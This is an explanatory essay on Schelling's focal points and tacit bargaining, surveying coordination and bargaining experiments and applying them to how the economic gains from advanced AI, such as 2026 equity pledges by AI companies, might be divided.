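# Focal points and the tacit division of the gains from AI

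## What a focal point is, and why dividing a gain needs one

A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one. The American economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his simplest examples is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each has to choose the place that both will see as the obvious meeting place. It does not help the husband to go where he or even his wife would prefer, because she is also trying to guess where he will go. Schelling thought such couples have a good chance of meeting, far better than if they searched at random.

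People make the same kind of guess when they have to divide something. Suppose that a wide range of divisions would leave every party better off than no agreement, and that each party would like a larger share. They have a strong reason to agree but no obvious reason to choose one of these divisions over another. In practice they often settle on one simply because it stands out, such as an even split or the shares they already hold.

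Advanced AI may pose this problem on a very large scale. The AI gains are the income, wealth and other benefits that advanced AI adds to what the parties would have had without it. AI companies, their workers, governments and the public in different countries could share these gains in many proportions. To split them, the parties need a division rule, which is a principle for turning a total gain into shares, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to population. Philosophers argue about which division rules are just, but which rule people would actually converge on is a separate question that depends on what each party expects the others to do.

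### The $100 problem

Schelling put a small version of the problem to an informal sample of people. Two partners can have $100 if they can agree how to divide it without communicating. Each writes down a claim. If the two claims add up to $100 or less, each partner gets what he or she claimed. If they add up to more, neither gets anything. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Two of the other four claimed slightly less to be safe, $49 and $49.99.

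In this sample, $50 was an excellent claim because it was compatible with at least 38 of the 40 claims. Someone who claimed $50 against a randomly chosen member could expect at least $47.50. A claim of $60 would have succeeded against at most two members, for an average of at most $3.

This is tacit bargaining, in which the parties settle a division with little or no communication, each acting on what it expects of the others. In explicit bargaining, they settle it through offers and counter-offers. Game theorists call the $100 problem a Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash. The two players claim shares x and y of a total T. If x + y ≤ T, each receives what they claimed. If x + y > T, both receive nothing.

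The standard way to work out what players would do if they cared only about their own money is to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the second player is going to claim $30, the first player's best claim is $70. Claiming a cent more would push the total over $100 and leave both players with nothing, while claiming a cent less would get the first player a cent less. By the same argument, $30 is the second player's best claim if the first is going to claim $70, so 70–30 is an equilibrium.

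But that argument doesn't depend on the number 30. For any y from zero to T, x = T − y is a best reply to y, and y is a best reply to x. Every split that uses up the total is therefore an equilibrium, including 50–50 and 99–1. In whole cents, there are 10,001 such splits. Claims that add up to less than the total are not an equilibrium, because either player could ask for the remainder and get it. Claims that add up to more are not one either, because at least one player could get something instead of nothing by claiming less. The exception is when both claim the whole $100, since neither can then gain by backing down alone. Selfish players thus have a good reason to use up the total, but so far no reason to prefer one way of dividing it.

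The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) builds the same game up from a smaller one. Two people can each claim a whole bottle of wine or leave it to the other. This game has two equilibria, and in each of them one person takes the bottle. If they can also claim half a bottle, there is a third equilibrium, in which they share. The two lopsided equilibria remain, however, and if people may claim a half, it is hard to see why they may not claim a third or five-eighths. Adding the fair split, and then other splits, makes it harder for each person to guess what the other will claim.

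Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that this difficulty is a general one for economics. Players can't all keep expecting an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, because at least one of them would want to do something else. This reasoning gives a firm prediction when a game has a single equilibrium, but when a game has 10,001, it doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Following Schelling, Myerson argues that anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them all to expect it. Self-interest is then enough to make them play it.

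Without a focal point, two people can lose the whole gain on average, as an example from Myerson shows. They stand near an asset worth 99 to whoever gets it, and each decides separately whether to claim it or defer. If both claim, they fight, and each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another they swap roles. Myerson interprets these as situations in which one person or the other "owns" the asset. The remaining equilibrium treats them alike. Each claims with a probability of 99 percent, which makes claiming worth 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0 to the other, the same as deferring. They therefore fight about 98 times in 100 and, on average, get nothing. The example is extreme because the asset can't be divided, but both people are perfectly rational and lack only a shared idea of who should have it.

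### What makes an outcome stand out

What Schelling called "prominence" is now usually called salience, the quality of standing out from the alternatives to a given group of people at a given time. Salience depends on the people and the time as well as on the alternatives. Schelling observed that ordinary people lost in a circular field may well head for the middle, but only people with some mathematics would expect to meet each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular field.

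A focal point also works better if it is the only one of its kind. In another of Schelling's problems, parachutists with identical maps had to find each other without communicating. In one version, the map had a single house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house, so all eleven met. Four people each chose a different crossroads and met nobody. When the map had many houses and a single crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. "Go to a house" doesn't identify a meeting place when there are several houses, even if a house is more noticeable than a crossroads. A division rule that can be read in several ways has the same defect, however popular its general idea.

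Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, distinguish payoff-based cues from label-based cues. A payoff-based cue is a feature of the shares themselves that makes a division stand out. The plainest example is equality, since 50–50 looks different from 63–37 even to someone who knows nothing about the players. A label-based cue is a feature outside the payoffs, such as a name, a position or a precedent. If an experimenter calls the two players King and Duke, the titles may be enough to suggest the equilibrium that favours the King, although they don't change the payoffs.

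This distinction matters for interpreting the experiments. Someone who claims $50 may be predicting the partner's claim, or may simply like equal shares or feel guilty about taking more. Nobody can tell which of these reasons lay behind Schelling's 36 claims of $50. Hardly anyone prefers one arbitrary label to another, so when changing a label changes people's choices, that is much better evidence that they were trying to coordinate. For this reason, most experimental tests of focal points have used labels. Precedent is harder to classify. It lies outside the payoffs, but people may also feel that an earlier agreement entitles them to something, as Isoni and colleagues acknowledge.

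Both sorts of cue could influence how the gains from AI are divided. An equal share for every person would stand out because of the shares themselves. If a company gave away the same percentage as a rival had the month before, the cue would be the rival's example.

### Heads or tails, with and without a conflict

It is easy to observe people settling on a salient answer, though there is some dispute about how they reason their way to it. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize for both partners if they named the same side. This is a pure coordination game, in which the players win by matching and do not care which match they reach. Heads was chosen by 36 people and tails by 6.

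Then he changed the prizes, so that one partner, A, did better if they matched on heads and the other, B, did better if they matched on tails. That makes it a battle-of-the-sexes game, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. (The name comes from a textbook story about a couple who want to spend the evening together and disagree about where.)

| A names | B names | Prizes in the first version | Prizes in the second version |
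|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | The same for both | A $3, B $2 |
| Tails | Tails | The same for both | A $2, B $3 |
| Heads | Tails | None | None |
| Tails | Heads | None | None |

The second version is already a division problem. Isoni and colleagues describe the battle of the sexes as a Nash demand game reduced to two possible splits, each favouring a different player.

Sixteen of 22 As chose heads, which offered them the larger prize. But 15 of 22 Bs also chose heads, giving up their chance of the extra dollar. This was the better choice because, given what the As did, heads paid a B about $1.45 on average and tails about 82 cents. If every player had gone for the $3, nobody would have matched and nobody would have won anything.

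A convenient way to measure how well a group coordinates is the match probability, the chance that parties choosing independently pick the same rule (or, here, the same side of a coin). For two people from the same group, take the share of the group that chooses each option, square it, and add up the squares:

M = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Each person picks option 1 with probability p₁, so both pick it with probability p₁², and the same goes for every other option. Suppose that 60 percent of people would pick equal shares, 30 percent would pick shares in proportion to contributions, and 10 percent would leave existing shares as they are. The probability that two people pick the same option is then M = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Even though most people would pick equal shares, two people from this group would pick different options 54 percent of the time, so a rule needs much more than majority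 support before strangers can rely on it.

The formula gives (36/42)² + (6/42)², or about 0.76, for Schelling's first version, against 0.50 for people who toss a coin to decide. In the second version the partners come from two groups with different habits, so we multiply one group's shares by the other's, which gives (16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22), or about 0.58. Conflict made matching less likely, but the players still did better than chance. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and with 22 people on each side these figures are rough.

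At those rates, an A could expect about $1.66 and a B about $1.25. Two people who choose at random can expect $1.25 each. The tendency to choose heads was therefore worth about 41 cents to the average A and essentially nothing to the average B, even though any single B did better by choosing heads than tails.

The loser's position is even clearer with three players. Schelling gave each person one of the letters A, B and C and asked them to write all three letters in some order. If the three lists agreed, the owner of the first letter got $3, the owner of the second $2 and the owner of the third $1. Otherwise, nobody got anything. Nine of 12 As wrote ABC, as did 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs. The Cs, who stood to get least from alphabetical order, wrote it at the highest rate. One person drawn from each group would have agreed with the other two on ABC about 55 percent of the time, while three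 people who ordered the letters at random would agree about 3 percent of the time. The alphabet has no bearing on who deserves $3, but it gave the players a way to divide the $6, and a C got $1 instead of nothing when all three used it. The experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a smaller share as readily when the sums are large or when they can talk.

### Why the division of AI gains is partly tacit

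Companies and governments can and do talk to each other, but much of the division of the gains from AI is going ahead without any meeting at which all the parties could settle it.

Competing companies are not free to agree on how to divide a market or its proceeds. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or minutes, and they treat an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the offer. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal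 agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote in that essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that the companies need not wait for one.

These are allegations, and they concern the pace of development, not the division of income. Still, a company lawyer who has read the complaint will be wary of four rivals meeting to fix the percentage of equity each should give away. Even without a meeting, coordinating by signals carries some legal risk if, as the plaintiffs claim, a public statement and a public reply can amount to an agreement.

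Governments can bargain over tariffs at the World Trade Organization, but the United States, China and other countries have no comparable body for bargaining over shares of the income from AI. A state that wants part of the gains will mostly act at home, through taxes or stakes in its own companies, and guess how other states will respond.

Meanwhile, in October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund as it prepared to list on the stock market, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026). Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, promised to give every child in America one share of SpaceX in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). A percentage of a company and a share per child are different division rules. In both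 cases, everyone else could only react to the announcement.

Legislators can also set a share without the companies' consent. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in a public stake, a share of AI companies' equity that a government or public fund holds for its citizens. According to Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), a personal newsletter, Sanders wants a national stake of 50 percent in the major companies, a portfolio of about $7 trillion. Members of Congress would bargain with one another over such a bill. The companies could lobby, but if the bill passed, they could not turn it down.

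Some of the gains are also divided by explicit bargaining, sometimes over large sums. OpenAI has reportedly talked with White House officials for over a year about donating between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to a fund for citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). The two sides can make offers and counter-offers, and they have much to negotiate because the top of that range is five times the bottom. Investors and employees of AI companies also negotiate their shares of the gains through ordinary contracts.

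Even so, the talks between OpenAI and the White House cannot settle what the other companies will do. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times, that Altman was floating the idea of 5 percent from each of the leading AI companies. OpenAI can bargain only over its own 5 percent, so Anthropic and Google have to form their own view of what officials, the public and their rivals will come to regard as the normal amount. Three months later, Anthropic also named 5 percent. The match could be due to coincidence, a common liking for small round numbers, or Anthropic's guess about what everyone else would by then be expecting.

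## How people reason their way to the same answer

The husband and wife in Schelling's department store could guess at each other's guesses forever without settling on a meeting place, because any place is a good choice for either of them if they expect the other to choose it. People often do make matching choices, so something must end this reasoning.

Economists have two main explanations for how people reach the same answer. One is that players look for a rule that would serve all of them if they all followed it. The other is that they predict what a less thoughtful person would do and respond to that. Both explain why people trying to name the same side of a coin say heads when the prizes are equal, but their predictions differ when the prizes are unequal.

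### Why it helps to be the only one

Schelling's parachutists did better with a landmark that was the only one of its kind. Suppose a map shows one crossroads and three identical houses. Two people who both go to the crossroads are certain to meet, but if each picks a house at random, they meet with probability 1/3. With n houses the probability is 1/n, so adding houses makes them less useful as a meeting place even though it makes them more prominent on the map.

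Uniqueness can make up for a smaller prize. If two people each win H for meeting at one of the n houses and C for meeting at the crossroads, the crossroads is the better choice whenever C > H/n. With three houses and a prize of $9 for meeting at one of them, the crossroads is the better choice if its prize is above $3.

People seem to recognise, without calculating, that a unique answer is easier to coordinate on. Schelling found that people who simply name a positive number tend to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When his respondents had to name the same number as each other, two-fifths chose 1. People have many favourite numbers and no good way to decide which is the most popular, but there is only one smallest positive whole number.

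Counting the members of a kind helps only if the players sort the options into the same kinds. The economist Michael Bacharach built a theory on this point, in which people choose among options as they describe them to themselves. A person's way of describing the options is called a frame. In an example from Janssen's *Focal Points* (1997), two players win a prize if they pick the same one of ten wooden blocks. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. One red block has a wavy grain, and the other nine blocks have a straight grain. Everyone notices the colours, but only a fraction v of people notice the grain.

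Someone who sees only colours can pick any block, a red block or a yellow block. If their partner does the same, the chances of matching are 1/10, 1/8 and 1/2 respectively, so yellow is best. Someone who notices the grain can also pick the only wavy block, but a partner who hasn't noticed the grain will pick a yellow one. If everyone who notices the grain picks the wavy block, each of them matches only when their partner has noticed it too, which happens with probability v. If they all picked yellow instead, they would match with probability 1/2. The wavy block is therefore better only if v is greater than 1/2.

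The same trade-off applies to division rules. A formula that singles out one way to share the AI gains is of little use to a government if most other governments have never thought of the formula. Janssen points out, however, that unless researchers can measure v separately from people's choices, they can use Bacharach's theory to explain almost any choice by picking a suitable value of v.

### Team reasoning

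Players who have listed their options still need a reason to pick the best one, and it is surprisingly hard to find one in standard game theory. *Team Reasoning*, a survey of the theory and evidence, illustrates this with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. In experiments, almost everyone chooses Hi. But Hi is the best reply to Hi and Lo is the best reply to Lo, so both are equilibria, and a player who considers only best replies has no reason to rule out Lo.

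Bacharach and another economist, Robert Sugden, proposed that players ask "What should we do?" instead. In team reasoning, each player works out which combination of choices would be best for the group and then does their part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is obviously for both to choose Hi. In heads or tails, the players would succeed half the time if each named a side at random, but always if each named the side that people usually mention first, so a team reasoner names heads.

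Janssen recounts an exchange between two philosophers that casts doubt on that last step. It concerns people trying to meet at one of two London railway stations. David Gauthier argued that rational travellers should go to the more salient station, since their only alternative is to ignore salience and pick at random. Margaret Gilbert replied that the travellers could also think of the less salient station, and that a rule of always going there would work just as well. Team reasoners therefore need some shared sense of which rule will occur to both of them first. According to *Testing team reasoning*, the theory also applies only if players identify with the group, which rival companies and governments may not do.

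### Level-k reasoning

The other account doesn't require players to reason as a team. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) explain coordination by level-k reasoning, in which players think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the partner, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Level-0 players need not exist, as long as other players imagine them. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels.

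The prediction depends on how level-0 players choose. In the version that Crawford and colleagues used for labelled games, level-0 players choose the higher payoff and use the labels only to break ties. If heads and tails have equal payoffs, they pick heads because it is the more familiar word. Level-1 players pick heads to match them, and players at every higher level pick heads too.

### One game, two predictions

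Now take Schelling's unequal version of heads or tails, in which heads pays A $3 and B $2, and tails pays the reverse. There is no tie to break, so level 0 ignores the labels. A level-0 A picks heads, and a level-0 B picks tails. A level-1 A expects B to pick tails and therefore gives way by picking tails too. The choices keep alternating from there:

| Level | A picks | B picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Tails |
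| 1 | Tails | Heads |
| 2 | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |

Two players at the same level never match. At level 1, each picks the option with the larger prize for the other player, and at level 2, each picks the option with the larger prize for themselves. Players match only if one is at an odd level and the other at an even level. If a fraction q of all players are at odd levels, the match probability is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. On this account, the label "heads" does not help players coordinate once the prizes differ.

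Team reasoners would consider rules for the pair to follow. If each goes for the $3, they never match. If each picks at random, they average $1.25 each. "Both pick heads" gives A $3 and B $2 for certain. B would prefer a rule that favours tails, but heads is the rule that both are likely to think of, and $2 is better than $1.25. So both pick heads and always match.

Schelling's results lie between the two predictions. In the table above, As pick heads at exactly the levels where Bs pick tails, so if the As and Bs are similar people, the percentages of each group choosing heads should add up to 100. Under team reasoning, they should add up to 200. In fact, 73% of As and 68% of Bs chose heads, for a total of 141. But when Crawford and colleagues ran games of this kind with proper incentives, even a slight inequality in the prizes removed most of the labels' effect.

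Isoni and colleagues report that when the larger prize was $5.10 and the smaller $5, players favoured by the label were less likely than the others to choose it. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most players went for their own larger prize. Level-k reasoning can explain this pattern if level-0 players only lean towards the higher payoff, choosing it with probability p. With prizes L and S, a level-1 player earns L(1 − p) on average by insisting on the larger prize and Sp by settling for the smaller, so settling is better if p > L/(L + S). For these three games, that threshold is about 0.505, 0.545 and 0.667. If p were 0.52, level-1 players would settle when the prizes differed by 10 cents and insist when they differed by a dollar, as most people did. However, this explanation requires p to fall in a narrow range, and the theory gives no independent reason why it should.

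### Experiments that pull the accounts apart

In the first controlled tests of Schelling's puzzles, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared people who had to give the same answer as a partner with people who simply gave an answer. According to Janssen, the probability of a match among those trying to match was 0.80 for a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. The others matched much less often. Players evidently do more than say the first thing that comes into their heads. They could be looking for a good rule, as in team reasoning, or predicting the first thing that comes into the partner's head, as in level-k reasoning. The two lead to much the same answers here.

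Labels that stand out for being unpleasant give a better test of how players choose. A person with no need to match would presumably prefer a smiling face to a sad one, yet players who need to match often choose a label because it is the only unpleasant one. This is easier to explain if they are looking for something unique than if they are copying a naive person's favourite.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) studied games in which the unique option paid less than the others. In a typical game, players could match on any of four options that paid 10 each or on a fifth that paid 9 each, and the options' names didn't help them coordinate. Two people who choose among the four 10s at random can expect 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 each, so a team should take the 9. Level-k players should choose a 10. Large majorities took the 9 in Amsterdam, while players in Nottingham spread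 themselves about evenly over all the options, which fits neither account. Across all their games, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

The difference may have come from the games in between. The Amsterdam players also did matching tasks in which the answer was the odd one out, and this may have led them to see the 9 as the odd one out as well. If so, a little recent experience can change what people find obvious.

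Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, then varied the payoffs systematically. At the University of Trento, 126 students played 18 games, each with three circles on a screen. Two of the circles were identical or mirror images of each other, and the third was different. Both players had to click on the same circle to win anything. Five of the games, with the payoffs to the two players in euros, were these:

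| The two similar circles | The third circle | Players choosing the third circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10–9 and 9–10 | 8–7 | 1.6% |
| 10–10 and 10–10 | 9–9 | 13.5% |
| 10–9 and 9–10 | 8–8 | 43.7% |
| 10–9 and 9–10 | 9–9 | 69.0% |
| 11–9 and 9–11 | 10–10 | 88.9% |

Team reasoning predicts that players will choose the third circle in all five games, because choosing at random between the other two fails half the time. Level-k reasoning predicts that players above level 0 will never choose it. Each prediction is badly wrong for at least one game in the table. Across all 18 games, team reasoning correctly predicted whether more or less than a third of players would choose the third circle in 11 games, and level-k reasoning did so in 12.

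Players were most willing to use the third circle when it paid both of them the same and the alternatives didn't. They mostly avoided it when either alternative would have been better for both. Given the students' choices in the game with two 10–10 circles, a random pair would have matched about 42 percent of the time and earned about €4.20 each. They would have earned €9 each if both had chosen the third circle.

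Faillo and colleagues don't think a simple liking for equal shares explains the high figures. In the game where 69 percent chose 9–9, a player who was only replying to a naive partner would have to prefer 9–9 to getting 10 while the partner got 9, which means giving up a euro without helping anyone. More plausibly, the players chose 9–9 because it was the one equal division and they expected their partners to see it that way too.

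### When claiming everything costs nothing

Matching games don't look much like bargaining, since nobody in them claims anything. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) had 100 people divide valuable discs scattered on a grid. Each player had a base on one side of the grid and claimed as many discs as they liked, without seeing the other's claims. Players got the discs that only they had claimed. If both players claimed a disc, or neither did, its value was lost.

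Under these rules, claiming another disc can never reduce your earnings. You gain the disc if your partner has left it, and if your partner has claimed it, you get nothing from it either way. Every player above level 0 should therefore claim everything, and two such players would get nothing. A team would instead share out the discs as evenly as possible, using distance from the bases to decide who takes which.

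In more than half of their games, 45 players claimed one side of the most even split available, and 41 claimed everything. Only 27 players made the same kind of claim in all 24 games. When some discs were nearer to one base than the other, players claimed the near ones much more often than the far ones. But because so many players claimed everything, joint earnings were only slightly higher with this cue (43 percent of the total value) than without it (40 percent).

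Some players didn't claim the more valuable disc even when it was nearer to them. In one game, a £6 disc lay near one player and a £5 disc near the other. Of the 50 players with the £6 disc on their side, 23 claimed both discs, 16 claimed only the £6 and 11 claimed only the £5. When both discs lay in the middle, 31 people claimed only the £5 and 19 only the £6. Giving up the larger disc was rarer when the discs were worth £10 and £1. Only two of the 50 players with the £10 disc on their side claimed just the £1.

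Level-k reasoning can explain why players give way in heads or tails, where a player who expects the partner to insist does better by yielding. It can't explain why they give way in the disc game, because claiming both discs is always at least as good as any other choice. Isoni and colleagues suggest that team reasoners who are unsure what the partner will do may put the team's interest before their own. Some players may also have read the layout differently. The experiment doesn't rule out ordinary goodwill either. Claiming a disc that the partner has also claimed destroys the partner's money, so a player with some goodwill and a fair idea of what the partner will claim has a reason to leave that disc alone. Whatever the motive, a party that a cue favours can't assume that the others will expect it to take the larger share.

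### What remains unsettled

Most people in these experiments seem able to reason in both ways, and no theory reliably predicts which one they will use. Team reasoning doesn't explain why a small conflict of interest weakens a focal point, since someone who can use a label to find the best rule for the pair should still be able to use it when one player gets slightly more. Level-k reasoning explains that, but not why players settle on the only equal division when a naive player would want something else. Its supporters could assume a different kind of naive player for each game, but the theory would then predict little.

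Researchers also disagree about which way of thinking comes first. In their review of bargaining experiments, Isoni and colleagues cite one study that found focal points to be intuitive and another that found the opposite.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski, who read the messages that players wrote to recommend a choice to others. Faillo and colleagues note that very few messages mentioned how hard it is for two people to settle on one of two equivalent options. Many of the Trento students who passed over the 9–9 circle may have missed this difficulty too. If so, telling them about it might have changed their choice.

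## Equal division, and the question of what is equal

The Trento students were most likely to choose the third circle when it was the only one that paid both players the same. People are similarly drawn to equality when they divide a sum of money. Suppose two partners who know nothing about each other have to divide a total T, and each looks for a rule that both could follow. The rule can't depend on which partner is the first player, because they have no way to agree on that. If it gives one partner x and the other T − x, swapping the partners must leave both amounts unchanged. So x = T − x, and x = T/2. With n people, the same argument gives each person T/n.

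The even split is the only division that stays the same when the partners swap shares, so they can find it without any facts about themselves. Partners who both think of "60–40" still have to work out who gets the 60, because 40–60 is also a possible answer.

Schelling warned that this is also the weakness of the even split as a standard of fairness. He thought it looks fair in the $100 problem only because the partners have no information that would make it seem unfair, such as where the money came from, who needs it more or who has a legal claim to it. People haggling over a kidnapper's ransom can also split the difference, but the result isn't particularly fair. An even split also seems less obvious when one person has lost $16 and another has found it. Governments and AI companies know a good deal about one another's incomes, investments and needs, so they have plenty of grounds for arguing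 that an even split would be unfair.

### Other reasons to split evenly

Schelling wrote that an even split of $100 may seem plausible "for too many reasons". It may seem fair, it may reflect equal bargaining power, or it may just be salient, meaning that each partner sees that the other also finds it obvious.

Experiments with the ultimatum game show that people care about more than coordinating. One player, the proposer, offers a division of a sum of money, and the other, the responder, either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a cent, and a proposer who knew this would offer a cent. According to Isoni and colleagues, offers in most experiments are far larger, often averaging 40 to 50 percent of the sum. Half is often the most common offer, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Because responders see the offer before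 they decide, turning down 15 percent of the money can't help them coordinate, so they must want something besides money.

Responders may reject low offers because they dislike getting less than the other person. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled this in 1999 by subtracting a penalty from what a person earns. A responder who gets a share s, when s is less than half, values the outcome at s − α(1 − 2s), where 1 − 2s is the gap between the two shares and α measures how much the responder minds being behind. If s is less than α/(1 + 2α), this value is negative and the responder prefers to get nothing. For α = 1/3, that threshold is 20 percent.

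We can't tell from the offers alone why proposers offer half. They might dislike inequality, fear rejection, or expect to feel guilty about offering less. They might also be following a social norm of sharing equally, or offering what they expect both players to find obvious.

Economists can also derive an even split without appealing to fairness or salience. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns making offers, and each rejection shrinks the sum to a fraction δ of its previous size. Let v be the share a player gets when proposing. The other player could reject the offer and propose in the next round, which would be worth δv to them. The proposer therefore has to offer δv and keeps the rest, so v = 1 − δv, or v = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets about 53 percent if each rejection shrinks the sum by 10 percent, and about 50.3 percent if each shrinks it by 1 percent.

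Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches exactly one-half in a different way. Each player chooses a level of toughness, x₁ or x₂. If the talks succeed, the first player's share is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), but the talks collapse with probability (x₁ + x₂)/12. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse and less reason to be tough, so the shares must be equal in equilibrium. In this example, both players choose a toughness of 3 and the talks collapse half the time. Other assumptions about how toughness affects the talks can make the risk of collapse arbitrarily small while keeping the split even.

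All of these explanations fit an even split of $100 between two strangers. Experimenters can't separate them by changing the cue, as they can with labels, because changing the shares also changes what the players earn. Schelling pointed out that people can settle on an even split without talking, which shows that it can coordinate them, whatever other reasons they have for choosing it. He also suspected that fair results influence people partly because they attract attention.

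People's ideas of fairness may also adapt to what they have got used to doing. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, had groups of 12 people play a demand game 40 times with changing partners, for tickets in a lottery with a $10 prize. The players could have 4.1 tickets each, but they could also have other combinations, such as 8.4 for one and 2.9 for the other. Some groups first played ten practice games against a computer that steered them towards the equal split. They started out near it but then drifted towards unequal splits that were equilibria of the game. (The equal split wasn't quite an equilibrium, because claims slightly over the limit still had some chance of succeeding.)

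When Binmore and his colleagues later asked the players what a fair claim would be, the median answer in each group was close to the median claim the group had ended up making. The players had switched roles throughout, so an unequal split didn't give the same person less every time, which may have made equality easier to give up.

### Equal tickets or equal money

In a series of experiments, the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues had people bargain over things that they could divide equally in two ways. Two players had to share 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, but one player's prize was larger than the other's. If they didn't agree before time ran out, neither got anything.

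Suppose the prizes are $20 and $5. If each player takes 50 tickets, they have the same chance of winning, but the $20 player wins $10 on average and the $5 player only $2.50. To make their expected winnings equal, the $20 player must take t tickets such that 20 × t/100 = 5 × (100 − t)/100, which gives t = 20. In general, if the prizes are A and B, the player with prize A must take a fraction B/(A + B) of the tickets.

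| Rule | Tickets for the $20 player | Tickets for the $5 player | Expected winnings, $20 player | Expected winnings, $5 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tickets | 50 | 50 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Equal expected money | 20 | 80 | $4 | $4 |

Roth used lottery tickets to remove attitudes to risk from the problem. A player could win either the prize or nothing, so both cautious and reckless players would want as many tickets as possible. The leading theories of bargaining were based only on the players' preferences and the agreements open to them, so they predicted 50 tickets each, regardless of what the prizes were and who knew about them.

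Roth and Michael Malouf ran the first of these experiments in 1979. Players exchanged offers and messages through separate computer terminals without knowing who their partners were. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports that when both prizes were $1 and the players could divide the tickets as they liked, every pair split them evenly. In another game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so equal expected money required a 75–25 split in favour of the player with the smaller prize. Among eight pairs who knew only their own prizes, that player got 2.5 fewer tickets than the other on average. Among 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the same player got 34.6 more, roughly a 67–33 split. But *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) reports that pairs who knew both prizes tended to agree on one of the two equal splits, 50–50 or 75–25, rather than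 on something near this average.

People who bargained face to face agreed on more uniform divisions. In a 1975 experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each player earned 40 cents.

Players who know both prizes have more arguments to use, and Roth at first thought that this might explain the results. He tested the idea in 1981 with Malouf and Keith Murnighan by stating the prizes in chips, which each player could later exchange for money at a private rate. Some pairs knew how many chips were in both prizes but not what the partner's chips were worth. A player with the smaller number of chips could use the same argument as a player with the smaller number of dollars: "Your prize is bigger, so I should get more tickets."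 It didn't work. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that these pairs settled near 50 tickets each, while pairs who also knew the cash values moved towards equal expected money. (Isoni and colleagues describe the first group as equalising their expected chips, which contradicts this account by one of the original experimenters.)

Chips did matter when they were the thing to be divided. When Roth and Malouf had people share chips directly, players who didn't know what the chips were worth to their partner usually took the same number each. They mostly did so even in a game where one player had to give up two chips for the other to gain one. John Nash's theory of bargaining predicts 75 chips for one player and 37.5 for the other in that game, and so does Rubinstein's model if the players lose little by delaying. The average gaps in two groups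 were 7.3 and 3.8 chips, compared with the predicted 37.5. Equal bargaining power doesn't easily explain such small gaps, but they are what we would expect if people look for an equality that both can see.

Crawford (2013) summarises the lottery results as a ranking in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides. Players equalise money if both know enough to do it. Otherwise they equalise tickets, with chips ranked last.

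### Who has to know

Equal expected money became a focal point even when only the player who would benefit from it knew both prizes. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) gave one player a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and varied which of them knew both. They told half of the pairs who knew what. Players in the other pairs learned only that their partner might or might not know both prizes. The table combines Roth's account of the agreements with the rates of disagreement in *Nash Bargaining*, another set of lecture slides.

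| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered | Disagreements if players knew who knew what | Disagreements if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | Equal tickets | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | Equal tickets | 20% | 17% |
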